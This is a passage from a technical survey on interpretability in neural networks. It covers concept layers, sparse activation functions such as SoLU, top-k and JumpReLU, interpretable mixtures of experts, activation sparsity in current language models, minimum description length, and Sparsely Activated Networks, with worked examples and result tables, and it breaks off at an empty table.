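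Removing the remainder would have raised the share to 100% by construction. Guide Labs compared the two designs in smaller models and kept the remainder because removing it reduced capability too much. This is some of the clearest evidence in the paper for a trade-off. Capability may stay fairly steady as the concepts' share rises to most of a prediction, then fall when they have to account for all of it. Two designs are too few to confirm that pattern, though researchers have measured the trade-off between capability and interpretability more fully for models with sparse weights.

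A named concept can also encode information that its name doesn't mention. The paper gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The calculation of the concept's effect on the output would still be exact, but a reader would misunderstand the reason for that effect. To limit this, Guide Labs often replaced the model's own concept estimates with the correct labels early in training.

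Even a perfect concept layer would explain only the last step of the model's computation. It can show that a concept such as "state elections" raised the score of a word, but not how the transformer recognised that the text was about state elections. That recognition happens in ordinary transformer layers, which Guide Labs doesn't claim people can understand. Their neurons may be as polysemantic as those of any other language model.

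## Sparse activation functions and their effect on language models

Steerling's concept layer does not change the neurons inside the transformer. A more direct approach is to make those neurons sparsely active by changing their activation function, in the hope that a neuron that is active less often is more likely to have a single meaning.

### Why few active units should be easier to name

This hope goes back to sparse coding, an idea from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field looked for a set of patterns from which they could build any small patch of a natural photograph, using only a few patterns at a time. In simplified form, they minimised

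squared error of (patch − Σ aᵢ × patternᵢ) + λ × Σ |aᵢ|

where aᵢ is the strength of pattern i in the patch, and λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The resulting patterns were short edges, each with its own position and angle, much like those that cells in the brain's first visual area respond to. Neuroscientists usually justify sparse coding by biology or by the statistics of images, but Elhage and colleagues suspect that much of its popularity comes from how easy its patterns are to interpret.

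A penalty on the total size of a layer's activations can line units up with features. Suppose a layer has two units and must represent two features, each either 0 or 1. If each feature has its own unit, the first feature alone gives activations of (1, 0), whose sizes add up to 1. If both directions are rotated by 45°, it gives (0.71, 0.71), whose sizes add up to 1.41. The penalty therefore favours one unit per feature.

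When both features are present, the rotated version has the lower penalty instead, because (0, 1.41) adds up to only 1.41, while (1, 1) adds up to 2. But this seldom matters if the features are rare. If each is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the other, the average penalty is 0.10 with separate units and 0.14 with rotated ones. So sparsity can undo the kind of polysemanticity that comes from a rotation.

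### One vector through six activation functions

The table compares five sparse or nearly sparse functions with GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU that is common in language models. The example is a layer of six units whose sums for one input are (3.0, −2.5, 0.4, 0.3, 2.8, −0.1).

| Function | Rule | Output | L0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GELU | multiply x by the share of a standard normal distribution below x | (3.00, −0.02, 0.26, 0.19, 2.79, −0.05) | 6 |
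| ReLU | set negative values to zero | (3.0, 0, 0.4, 0.3, 2.8, 0) | 4 |
| Top-k, with k = 2 | keep the two largest values | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 2.8, 0) | 2 |
| Subtracting threshold of 0.5 | subtract 0.5, then apply ReLU | (2.5, 0, 0, 0, 2.3, 0) | 2 |
| JumpReLU, threshold of 0.5 | keep values above 0.5 unchanged | (3.0, 0, 0, 0, 2.8, 0) | 2 |
| SoLU | x × softmax(x) | (1.493, −0.005, 0.015, 0.010, 1.141, −0.002) | 6 |

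All six functions set the −2.5 to zero or close to it, although it is one of the largest sums in magnitude. If a strongly negative sum is informative, the network needs another unit with the opposite weights to represent it.

Top-k and JumpReLU give the same output here, but they can differ on other inputs because top-k fixes L0 in advance, while JumpReLU's threshold lets it vary. If all six sums were below 0.5, JumpReLU would keep none of them and top-k would still keep two. If three sums were close to 3, JumpReLU would keep all three and top-k would drop one.

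The subtracting threshold has the same effect as an L1 penalty in the simplest case, where an activation a is chosen to minimise ½(a − x)² + λ|a|. The first term penalises the distance between a and a target value x, and the second penalises the size of a. For positive a, the slope is a − x + λ, which is zero at a = x − λ. With λ = 0.5, a value of 3.0 becomes 2.5. An L1 penalty thus removes weak activations but also makes strong ones too small. JumpReLU avoids this shrinkage.

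SoLU is short for "softmax linear unit". Softmax raises e to the power of each sum, then divides each result by their total to give shares that add up to 1. The first and fifth units get shares of 0.50 and 0.41. No output is exactly zero, but these two units account for about 99% of the outputs' total size. Raising one unit's sum can also lower another unit's output, which neuroscientists call lateral inhibition. For example, raising the fifth sum from 2.8 to 2.9 lowers the first output from 1.49 to 1.43.

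### How units learn and die

The activation function also determines which units learn from an input. Training adjusts weights according to gradients, which measure how a small change in a weight or activation would affect the loss. *BitSparse* (Zhu, Sun et al., 2026) gives these gradients for ReLU and for squared ReLU, which squares the positive activations. If a unit has input sum z and the gradient at its activation is g, the gradient at z is g for ReLU and 2zg for squared ReLU when z is positive. When z is negative, the gradient at z is zero for both functions. The gradients for the unit's outgoing weights are also zero in that case, because they are proportional to its activation, which is zero.

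A unit therefore learns nothing from an input on which it is at zero. In the example, four units learn with ReLU and only two with top-k. A unit that is at zero on every training input gets no gradient, so it is likely to stay at zero. Researchers call such a unit dead. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found dead units in the sparse layers they trained, and periodically reset them to match inputs that the layer represented badly. A low average L0 can mean that each unit is selective or that many units are dead.

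Learning JumpReLU's threshold during training is also difficult, because a tiny change in the threshold usually changes no output. The gradient with respect to the threshold is then zero, so training needs an approximation. With SoLU, every unit gets some gradient, though it can be small. In the example, the slope of the third unit's output with respect to its own sum is about 0.05, compared with 1 for ReLU.

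### SoLU in models of up to 50 billion parameters

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues replaced GELU with SoLU in language models that had between 1 and 64 layers. They expected SoLU to discourage the network from spreading a feature over many neurons. In a layer of eight neurons, for example, a feature could produce either of these lists of sums, which have the same overall length of 4:

| Stage | Feature on one neuron | Feature on four neurons | Lengths |
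| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sums | (4, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0) | (2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0) | 4 and 4 |
| After SoLU | 3.5, then seven zeros | four times 0.44, then four zeros | 3.5 and 0.9 |
| After an added LayerNorm | 2.6, then seven times −0.4 | four times 1, then four times −1 | 2.8 and 2.8 |

SoLU leaves the first feature almost intact but shrinks the second to less than a quarter of its length. This creates an incentive during training to represent a feature with a single neuron.

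Models that used SoLU by itself performed like ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues note that one would expect this loss if superposition helps a network and SoLU suppresses it.

Adding a LayerNorm after SoLU recovered the lost performance. This standard operation subtracts the layer's average from each activation and divides the result by the standard deviation. With it, SoLU models performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size. The SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse at trivia questions, with no overall trend.

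#### What the LayerNorm lets through

The last row of the table suggests a less welcome reason for the recovery. The LayerNorm brings the spread-out feature back to the same length as the concentrated one. In general, multiplying a list v by a positive number α multiplies its deviations from the average and its standard deviation by α too, so LN(αv) = LN(v). The total by which softmax divides is one positive number for the whole layer, and it therefore drops out:

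LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Σ exp(xⱼ)) = LN(x · exp(x))

The division that makes neurons compete affects only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones Elhage and colleagues interpreted. It has no effect on what the rest of the network receives. The factor exp(x) still favours large sums over small ones, so some pressure towards a few strong neurons remains.

The researchers found signs that the network uses this loophole. One researcher sorted about a thousand examples of activations from a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more likely to have nothing to do with left or right. This check was informal and not blinded. If the result holds generally, SoLU makes some features easier to find but hides others in small activations, and anyone looking only at the activations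 before the LayerNorm could wrongly believe they had found all the features.

#### The ratings

To measure interpretability, members of the team spent one or two minutes per neuron reading about 20 text snippets that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from an ordinary model and 60 from a SoLU model, without knowing which model each neuron came from.

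In models with 1, 16, 24 and 40 layers, Elhage and colleagues marked about 35% of the ordinary neurons and 60% of the SoLU neurons as interpretable. That is about 84 and 144 neurons out of 240 of each type, a difference far too large to be due to chance. In the 64-layer model, which has 50 billion parameters, the shares were 33% and 42%, or about 20 and 25 neurons out of 60. Chance could easily produce a difference that small. The researchers don't know why the benefit shrank. One of their guesses is that larger models represent subtler concepts, which take more than two minutes to recognise.

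The team also rated a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU. Its rating was about halfway between those of the other two, so part of the gain may come from the LayerNorm.

SoLU helped the researchers find things they had missed in ordinary models, particularly in the first layers. They found a different neuron for the word "die" in each of German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and none of the three responded to the English word. A neuron in the middle layers responded to numbers only when they were counts of people. In a one-layer model, a neuron responded to base64, a way of writing data as seemingly random letters and digits. This neuron's output weights raised the probability of more base64, so the researchers could confirm their interpretation without relying on text examples.

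The SoLU researchers later became more pessimistic about the rating method, because further experiments made them doubt that a neuron's strong activations reveal much about the neuron in general. They consider the method especially unreliable when designers optimise for clean strong activations. SoLU does roughly this, so the increase from 35% to 60% probably overstates how much clearer its neurons are.

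Bills and colleagues also relied on strong activations, so the same doubt applies to the higher scores they got by changing the activation function. The functions they tried included a sparse one, which their co-author Gabriel Goh suggested, but OpenAI didn't say in its announcement how much the scores improved.

### Why a lone active neuron can still have several meanings

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, took sparsity to its limit by training some models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, because a single activation has no others to overlap with. Even so, many of the neurons were polysemantic.

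They explain this with four features, A to D, that are equally common and never occur together. Each one determines the next token. The layer has a single neuron, which is either on or off:

- If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's token with certainty and otherwise has to guess among three. Its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron is on for both A and B, the model always has to guess between two tokens. Its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

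The second solution has the lower loss, so training favours the polysemantic neuron. Bricken and colleagues conclude that language models will generally represent many features ambiguously rather than fewer features cleanly. They gave up on preventing polysemanticity through model design and instead added a sparse layer after training.

However, the example depends on a shortage of neurons. With three neurons, the network could use one each for A, B and C and recognise D by the absence of the others, reducing the loss to zero. A layer that is wide as well as sparse should therefore be less likely to combine features. Whether any realistic width is enough depends on how many useful features there are, which the toy models of superposition also left open.

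Sparse activation also doesn't limit how neurons connect to each other. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, a short online essay, distinguishes activation sparsity from circuit sparsity, in which most features have no connection to most others. Even if only five neurons in a layer are active on an input, each can affect every neuron in the next layer.

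### Language models with top-k layers

In *TopK Language Models*, Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with a built-in top-k function. It kept only the 64 largest entries of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The hidden state had 1,024 or 2,048 entries, so the function kept about 6% or 3% of them. The last two layers did not use top-k.

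Sparsity came in gradually. If f is an ordinary activation function such as ReLU, and m is 1 for the 64 largest entries and 0 for the rest, the output was

α · f(x) + (1 − α) · f(x) · m

with α falling from 1 to 0 over the first fifth of training. While α is above zero, entries outside the top 64 still contribute and still receive some gradient. This change made training converge better.

The results for the largest models, with 24 layers, include:

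| Width | Type | Perplexity | ARC-Easy | HellaSwag | LAMBADA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,024 | dense | 11.76 | 56.3% | 32.1% | 31.6% |
| 1,024 | top-k | 14.96 | 30.5% | 26.0% | 33.3% |
| 2,048 | dense | 9.33 | 64.1% | 37.5% | 38.8% |
| 2,048 | top-k | 11.63 | 32.6% | 27.9% | 35.1% |

ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are multiple-choice tests on which guessing gives about 25%. ARC-Easy consists of school science questions, and in HellaSwag the model chooses the right continuation of a text. In LAMBADA, the model predicts the last word of a passage.

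Takahashi and colleagues say that top-k doesn't materially harm performance, which is hard to reconcile with these results. The top-k models scored close to chance on HellaSwag and not much better on ARC-Easy. At both widths, an 8-layer dense model had lower perplexity than the 24-layer top-k model.

It isn't clear that sparsity itself causes most of the increase in perplexity. In tests with 8 layers and a width of 1,024, the dense model had a perplexity of 14.67. Keeping 512 entries of the hidden state raised it to 15.81, keeping 64 raised it to 16.13, and keeping only 8 raised it to 18.75. Most of the increase at 64 entries was therefore already present at 512, half the width. Perhaps applying a non-linear function to the hidden state hurts performance, since an ordinary transformer leaves it unrestricted. Keeping the last layers dense helped considerably, as the perplexity was 19.40 with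 no dense layers.

As evidence of interpretability, Takahashi and colleagues measured token entropy, which is how widely each entry's activation is spread over the vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. It was roughly 8 to 9.5 across most layers of the dense models and 6 to 7 in the top-k layers. If the entropy uses natural logarithms, an entry that responded equally to about 12,000 tokens would have a value of 9.4, and one that responded equally to about 670 would have a value of 6.5.

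This comparison favors the top-k models. An entry that is zero on more than 90% of inputs will tend to have a narrower spread, regardless of what it represents. In an ordinary transformer, no activation function acts on the hidden state, so there is no particular reason to expect its individual entries to represent features. Comparing the top-k models with feedforward neurons would be a stricter test.

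The intervention experiments are more informative. Adding a constant to one entry that responded to "work" made the model continue "Once upon a time" with a story about a power plant and a challenging project. Amplifying another entry produced a stream of number words. The entries therefore affect the output roughly in line with their labels, although the text was barely coherent and Takahashi and colleagues show only a handful of cases. With top-k, the same entry also came to respond to "work" in nearly all layers, which made it easy to follow the concept through the network and trace when and where the response emerged during training.

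*Improving Neuron-level Interpretability with White-box Language Models* (2024) also builds sparsity into the model. Its design, CRATE, is about the size of GPT-2 and has layers that carry out a form of sparse coding. Both projects build sparsity in because a sparse layer added after training reproduces the original activations imperfectly, whereas built-in sparse activations are the ones the model uses.

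### Experts designed for interpretability

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward block with several parallel blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. One can view the experts together as a single very wide layer in which most neurons are at zero because their experts aren't in use. Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* with MoE-X, a design that has eight experts, two of which are active at a time.

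MoE-X makes two changes to the usual design. The experts use ReLU, so that many neurons are at zero even within an active expert. The router also prefers experts that will have few active neurons. Computing every expert's activations to find out would defeat the purpose, so the router estimates their number. It treats an expert's weights as if they came from a normal distribution. The sums in that expert are then also normally distributed, with some mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the expected number of positive ones is

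D × Φ(μ/σ)

where D is the number of neurons in the expert and Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. With 2,048 neurons and μ/σ = −1.75, for example, about 82 would be active.

Yang and colleagues tested the design on chess, where the state of the board provides a known set of features. They trained eight-layer models on game records written as text. The coverage score is the average of how well the best neuron for each property of the board detects that property. The reconstruction score measures how well the board can be recovered from the neurons.

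| Model | Loss | Coverage | Reconstruction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Dense, SoLU | 0.216 | 0.306 | 0.343 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

In the dense models, both ReLU and SoLU made the neurons less interpretable by these measures. SoLU did especially badly at reconstruction, which is another reason to doubt the early ratings. But in the mixture of experts, ReLU helped. It reduced the average L0 from about 4,091 to 166 out of 4,096 neurons in the two active experts. Without the new router, ReLU raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 and left coverage about the same. Adding the router raised both scores slightly.

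This pattern fits the idea that sparsity needs width. The eight experts together have 16,384 neurons, four times as many as the dense models. In a separate experiment, Yang and colleagues found that sparsity usually improved coverage, and more so in larger models, although the sparsest setting wasn't always the best.

The extra neurons also make the comparison less fair. Yang and colleagues matched the models by the number of parameters in use at a time, not the total number. Because coverage counts only the best neuron for each property, a model with more neurons has more chances of a good match, even if its typical neuron is no easier to interpret.

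When trained on ordinary text, the smaller MoE-X had a perplexity of 19.42 on web text, compared with 22.83 for GPT-2 small and 18.36 for an ordinary mixture of experts. The larger version reached 14.78, slightly better than its ordinary counterpart's 15.43. In a test of interpretability, a language model wrote descriptions of 1,000 neurons and then used each description to judge which texts activated that neuron. The smaller MoE-X did about as well as GPT-2 with a sparse autoencoder, and the larger one did better. So MoE-X seems to gain interpretability without losing much accuracy, though it needs more parameters than a dense model.

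### How sparse current models are

Many models have sparse activations even though they weren't designed to be interpretable. At the start of training, about half of a ReLU layer's activations are zero, since a sum with random weights is as likely to be negative as positive. This share often rises during training, even without a sparsity penalty. Zhu and colleagues found that it rose from about 50% to 82% in a model with 162 million parameters that uses squared ReLU. In Nemotron-H, an NVIDIA model with 8 billion parameters and the same activation function, 92.7% of feedforward activations were zero, and the share was at least 91.7% in every batch of test data. Zhu and colleagues use these zeros to save memory during training.

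Adding a mild L1 penalty can make activations much sparser than ReLU alone does. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) combined ReLU with an L1 penalty on the average size of the feedforward activations. In a 1.5-billion-parameter model, an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer (16%) were active without the penalty, compared with fewer than 30 (about 0.5%) at the strength they recommend. Yang and colleagues had also tried an L1 penalty in their chess models, but found it hard to tune and ineffective at lowering L0.

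The penalty cost Cetin and colleagues almost nothing in accuracy:

| Parameters | Accuracy without penalty | Accuracy with penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 billion | 40.4% | 40.4% |
| 1 billion | 44.6% | 44.7% |
| 1.5 billion | 46.4% | 46.2% |
| 2 billion | 49.1% | 48.8% |

These are averages over seven tests of reasoning and common sense. The larger models were sparser, with the average number of active neurons falling from 39 in the smallest model to 24 in the largest. By this measure, the largest model has less to examine per input than the smallest, even though it has four times as many parameters.

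The number of active neurons varied widely between inputs. Fragments of web addresses, after which the next token is easy to predict, activated the fewest neurons. Words that carry a lot of information about a passage, such as "Vermont" and "formaldehyde", activated the most, so tracing an output back to its causes would take the most work for these words. In most layers, some tokens activated more than ten times as many neurons as the average. Stronger penalties eventually reduced accuracy, and preliminary experiments suggest that preventing dead neurons would help in very sparse models.

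Most current language models don't use ReLU, because smoother functions such as GELU and SiLU perform slightly better. Their feedforward blocks also usually have a gate. One set of weights computes a value for each neuron, another computes a gate that goes through the activation function, and the two results are multiplied to give the neuron's activation. These activations are almost never exactly zero, so L0 is a poor measure of their sparsity.

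Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, therefore measured how many activations they could remove with little loss of accuracy. For each input, they kept just enough of the activations with the largest absolute values to make up a share p of the total absolute value, and set the rest to zero. With p = 0.9, this rule keeps 3.0, 2.8 and −2.5 from the vector of six sums. They then looked for the highest sparsity at which a model retained at least 99% of its accuracy.

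The amount of sparsity that models tolerated varied a lot between tasks, but larger models generally tolerated more in the Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen families. In a mixture-of-experts model, the individual experts were themselves sparse, in addition to the sparsity from the router leaving some experts unused. LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, tolerated the removal of 68% of its neurons' activations on average.

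The removed activations may still be meaningful. A 1% drop in average accuracy could hide a complete failure on rare inputs, and in SoLU models the less visible features seemed to be in the small activations. This kind of sparsity is a reason to look at the strong activations first, but it doesn't justify ignoring the rest.

### Sparse for speed, seldom tested for readability

Most of this recent work aims at efficiency. Cetin and colleagues used sparsity to make their largest model process text 20.5% faster. *Spark Transformer* (2025) applies a fast approximation of top-k to both the feedforward and the attention layers, and tests it on Gemma-2 2B. None of these researchers set out to measure whether the remaining active neurons are easier to describe. Yang and colleagues note that researchers have studied sparse activation more for efficiency than for interpretability.

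Ordinary neurons may also be more interpretable than the case for sparse designs assumes. In *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) found that feedforward layers, including some to which they added top-k after training, were nearly as interpretable as separately trained sparse autoencoders. Readable neurons in a sparse model are therefore weak evidence by themselves that sparsity helped, because a comparable dense model might have been almost as readable.

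The models that Cetin and colleagues trained would allow a good test. The two models in each pair have the same size, training data and settings, and nearly the same accuracy, but one has far fewer active neurons. If descriptions predicted the full range of activations better in the sparse models, after leaving out dead neurons, the difference would be hard to attribute to anything but sparsity.

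## Minimum description length and Sparsely Activated Networks

A measure of how much a model leaves to explain needs to count both its active neurons and its weights, since a model can have fewer active neurons but just as many weights. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris proposed such a measure along with Sparsely Activated Networks, which describe a signal as a few scaled copies of a learned pattern. They compare their approach to minimum description length (MDL), a principle for judging an explanation by how many bits it takes to send both the explanation and the data.

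### Sending a model, then the data

Rissanen (1978), in *Modeling by Shortest Data Description*, observed that the number of digits needed to write down a series of measurements depends on the model that one assumes produced them. Rissanen therefore proposed choosing the model that gives the shortest description. An encyclopedia entry, *Minimum Description Length Principle*, credits this paper with a general way of building such descriptions from two-part codes. In a two-part code, a sender first transmits a hypothesis H and then the data D, using a code that takes advantage of H. The total length in bits is

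L(H) + L(D | H)

If the data have probability P(D | H) under H, the second part takes −log₂ P(D | H) bits, so data that are more likely under H take fewer bits to send.

Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses the example of a sequence of 10,000 binary digits with about four times as many 0s as 1s. Sending it digit by digit takes 10,000 bits. Suppose exactly 2,000 of the digits are 1s. The sender can state that number in 14 bits, after which each 0 takes 0.32 bits and each 1 takes 2.32 bits. The total is 14 + 7,219 = 7,233 bits. Sending a hypothesis, here the number of 1s, is worthwhile only if it saves more bits than it takes to state. For a sequence of only ten digits with two 1s, the same method takes 4 bits for the number and 7.2 for the digits, more than the ten bits needed to send the digits directly.

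The minimum description length principle guards against overfitting. A polynomial with enough coefficients can pass exactly through any set of points, but the coefficients then take about as many bits to send as the points themselves. A simpler curve that misses most points by a little usually takes fewer bits in total, even after counting the bits needed to correct its errors.

L(H) is the hard part to define because, as Grünwald warns, the same hypothesis can have a very long description in one code and a short one in another. One could use the length of the shortest computer program, which depends on the programming language only up to a constant. But no algorithm can find the shortest program for every dataset, and the constant can matter when the dataset is small. In practice people choose a more limited code, and the description length depends partly on that choice.

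### How many bits a neural network takes

*Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) applied MDL to neural networks. In its set-up, a sender and a receiver both know the inputs. The sender transmits the weights and then the network's errors, so the receiver can work out the correct outputs. An imprecise weight takes fewer bits to send than a precise one, so Hinton and van Camp added random noise to each weight and used training to find how much noise each weight could tolerate.

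They tested the method on peptide molecules, each described by 128 numbers. The network had 521 weights but only 105 training cases. Without any penalty on the weights, its squared error on new molecules was 0.967 times the error of always guessing the average, so it had learned almost nothing useful. With the penalty, this ratio was 0.286, slightly better than the 0.317 with ordinary weight decay.

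However, a useless network that predicted the average for every molecule had the shortest description. Hinton and van Camp called this "a serious embarrassment" for MDL or for their way of describing the weights. Training quickly reached this solution when they applied the full penalty from the start, so they began at 5% of the penalty and raised it in steps.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) measured how well much larger networks compress data. They counted the bits needed to send an image collection's labels to someone who already has the images. MNIST has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten categories.

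| Method | MNIST, kilobits | Accuracy | CIFAR-10, kilobits | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No network | 199 | 10% | 166 | 10% |
| Two-part code, 32 bits per weight | over 8,600 | 98.4% | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Two-part code, compressed weights | over 400 | 98.4% | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Noisy weights | 22.2 | 98.2% | 89.0 | 66.5% |
| Prequential code | 4.10 | 99.5% | 45.3 | 93.3% |

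Two-part codes make deep networks look like poor compressors, because sending the weights takes far more bits than sending the labels without a network. Noisy weights, based on Hinton and van Camp's method, do compress the labels, but on CIFAR-10 the network with the shortest description was inaccurate.

The prequential code transmits labels without sending the network's weights. The sender and receiver first agree on the network's design, the training procedure and the source of random numbers. The sender transmits a few labels without using the network. Both sides then train the same network on those labels, so the next batch takes fewer bits to send. They retrain on everything sent so far before each further batch. At the end the receiver has all the labels and can train an identical network. On MNIST this takes about 0.07 bits per label, compared with 3.3 bits without a network.

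One can also estimate how much of this length describes the network. Suppose the first 100 labels take 3 bits each to encode, the next 900 take 0.5 bits each, and the final network could encode all 1,000 at 0.2 bits each. The total is 750 bits, but a receiver who had the final network from the start would need only 200. The other 550 bits are an estimate of the information in the network's weights. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this quantity as the area between the learning curve and the final loss.

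A prequential code encodes only labels, not weights. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves that an excess of this kind can still serve as an upper bound on the description length of the weights. The proof measures that length relative to the weights the training procedure tends to produce, so typical weights have short descriptions. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends prequential codes for studying how networks adapt to new tasks, because nobody knows how the parameter count relates to a network's effective complexity.

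MDL can also distinguish a network trained on correct labels from one of the same size trained on random labels. Blier and Ollivier trained a network with noisy weights on both kinds of labels. Information in the weights made up about half of the total description length when the labels were correct, but the weights ended up containing no information when the labels were random.

Blier and Ollivier conclude that a large number of parameters does not prevent compression. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris hold the conflicting view that the successes of deep learning made descriptions longer. They correctly object that Blier and Ollivier left out the non-zero activations, but they also describe the result as compression of the input data, whereas Blier and Ollivier compressed only the labels. A short code for the labels doesn't show how compactly a network represents the images.

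### Why a short description can be unreadable

A zip file of a novel is much shorter than the novel and preserves every word, but nobody can read it. Compression replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones, so part of the file makes no sense without the rest. The prequential code is even harder for a reader to interpret, because it consists of a training procedure and a list of encoded labels, with no statement about what any neuron does.

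Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, therefore require explanations to have independent additivity as well as brevity. This means that an explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of the explanations of each one. Otherwise, a reader has to consider how the features interact, and 1,000 features already form about 500,000 pairs. A novel comes much closer to meeting this condition than a zip file, because a reader can understand most of its sentences without having read every earlier one.

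### How a Sparsely Activated Network works

Sparsely Activated Networks meet this condition in a simple way, because their output is a sum of separate patterns. Each pattern is a kernel, a short list of weights. The network processes a signal, such as a recording of a heartbeat, in four steps:

1. Slide the kernel along the signal. At each position, multiply the overlapping numbers and add up the products. This operation is a convolution, and the result is large where the signal resembles the kernel.
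2. Apply a sparse activation function. The few results that remain are spikes, each with a position and a height.
3. Convolve the spikes with the same kernel. This puts a copy of the kernel at each spike, scaled by the spike's height.
4. If there are several kernels, add up their reconstructions.

Training adjusts the kernels to reduce the average absolute difference between the reconstruction and the original signal. It uses no labels, and the network has no further layers.

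The choice of spikes determines how well this works. Take an invented signal of 12 samples, (0, 4, 7, 4, 0, 0, 0, 8, 14, 8, 0, 0), which contains a bump and a second bump twice as high. Let the kernel have the same shape as the bumps, with weights of 4/9, 7/9 and 4/9. The first step then gives

(1.8, 6.2, 9, 6.2, 1.8, 0, 3.6, 12.4, 18, 12.4, 3.6, 0)

Bizopoulos and Koutsouris compare three ways of selecting spikes from such a list, together with ReLU and the identity function, which keeps everything. The error in the table is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the signal's absolute values.

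| Function | Rule | Spikes kept | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top-k absolutes, k = 4 | keep the four largest absolute values | 9, 12.4, 18, 12.4 | 92% |
| Extrema-Pool, windows of 3 | keep the largest absolute value in each window | 9, 6.2, 18, 12.4 | 69% |
| Extrema, minimum distance 3 | keep peaks and valleys that are not too close to a larger one | 9, 18 | 0% |

Top-k places three of its four spikes on the higher bump, where the kernel copies add up and make the reconstruction much too high. Extrema-Pool spreads its spikes more evenly, but each bump peaks next to the edge of a window, so the neighbouring window adds an unnecessary spike.

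Extrema finds the points where the slope changes sign. It goes through these peaks and valleys from largest to smallest absolute height, removing any that lie within the minimum distance of one it has already kept. That leaves one spike per bump, and the reconstruction is exact. Training could reduce the errors of the other two functions by changing the kernel, but it could not as easily move their spikes to better places.

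In the experiments, the window and the minimum distance both equalled the kernel length m, and k was the signal length divided by m. These settings were meant to give the three functions similar numbers of spikes. They also make the kernel length control sparsity, since a longer kernel allows fewer spikes.

### One number for length and error

To compare networks, Bizopoulos and Koutsouris defined a metric they call φ, after an invented Greek word for being wrong and wordy at the same time. It combines the size of the description with the error of the reconstruction:

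φ = √(CR⁻² + L̃²)

CR is the compression ratio. Its inverse, CR⁻¹, is the size of the description relative to the original:

CR⁻¹ = (W + (dim + 1) × A) / n

Here W is the number of weights, A is the number of spikes, n is the number of samples in the input, and dim is 1 for a signal and 2 for an image. A spike counts as two numbers in a signal, its height and its position, and as three in an image, where the position has two coordinates. L̃ is the reconstruction error divided by the error of an all-zero reconstruction, so it is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for an all-zero one.

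One test signal comes from Apnea-ECG, a collection of heart recordings, and is split into pieces of 1,000 samples. The best Extrema network had a kernel of 72 weights and produced about 14 spikes, so its CR⁻¹ is (72 + 2 × 14) / 1,000 = 0.10. Its error L̃ was 0.31, and its φ was 0.32. The identity function reconstructs the signal almost perfectly, with an error of 0.03, but it keeps all 1,000 activations. Each activation counts as two numbers, so even with a single weight its CR⁻¹ is 2.00. Its φ is also 2.00 because the description is twice as long as the signal.

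Training can't minimise φ directly, because the count A provides no gradient. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris instead trained the networks on reconstruction error alone, with the activation function producing the sparsity, and used φ afterwards to choose the kernel length and the stopping point.

### Results on signals and images

The first experiment used one signal from each of 15 datasets in Physionet, an archive of medical recordings. Each signal had 12 pieces of 1,000 samples, six for training, two for choosing the model and four for testing. The networks had one kernel with between 1 and 250 weights. These are averages over the 15 published results:

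| Function | CR⁻¹ | L̃ | φ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identity | 2.00 | 0.03 | 2.00 |
| ReLU | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Top-k absolutes | 0.30 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Extrema-Pool | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Extrema | 0.14 | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Extrema-Pool and Extrema, the two functions that spread their spikes out, have shorter descriptions and smaller errors than top-k. Neither is clearly better. Extrema-Pool had the lowest φ on six signals and Extrema on five, they tied on three, and top-k won on one. But their errors are still large. On average they leave more than 40% of the signal's absolute size unexplained, and about 70% on a recording of drivers.

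The other experiments tested whether the reconstructions keep the information that matters for a task. Bizopoulos and Koutsouris trained a separate classifier on the reconstructions and compared its accuracy with that of one trained on the original data. They did this for an epilepsy dataset of 11,500 short recordings of brain activity in three classes, for MNIST, and for Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing. All of the Sparsely Activated Networks in these experiments had two kernels. The table gives the range of accuracy changes across kernel sizes, in percentage points.

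| Function | Epilepsy | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
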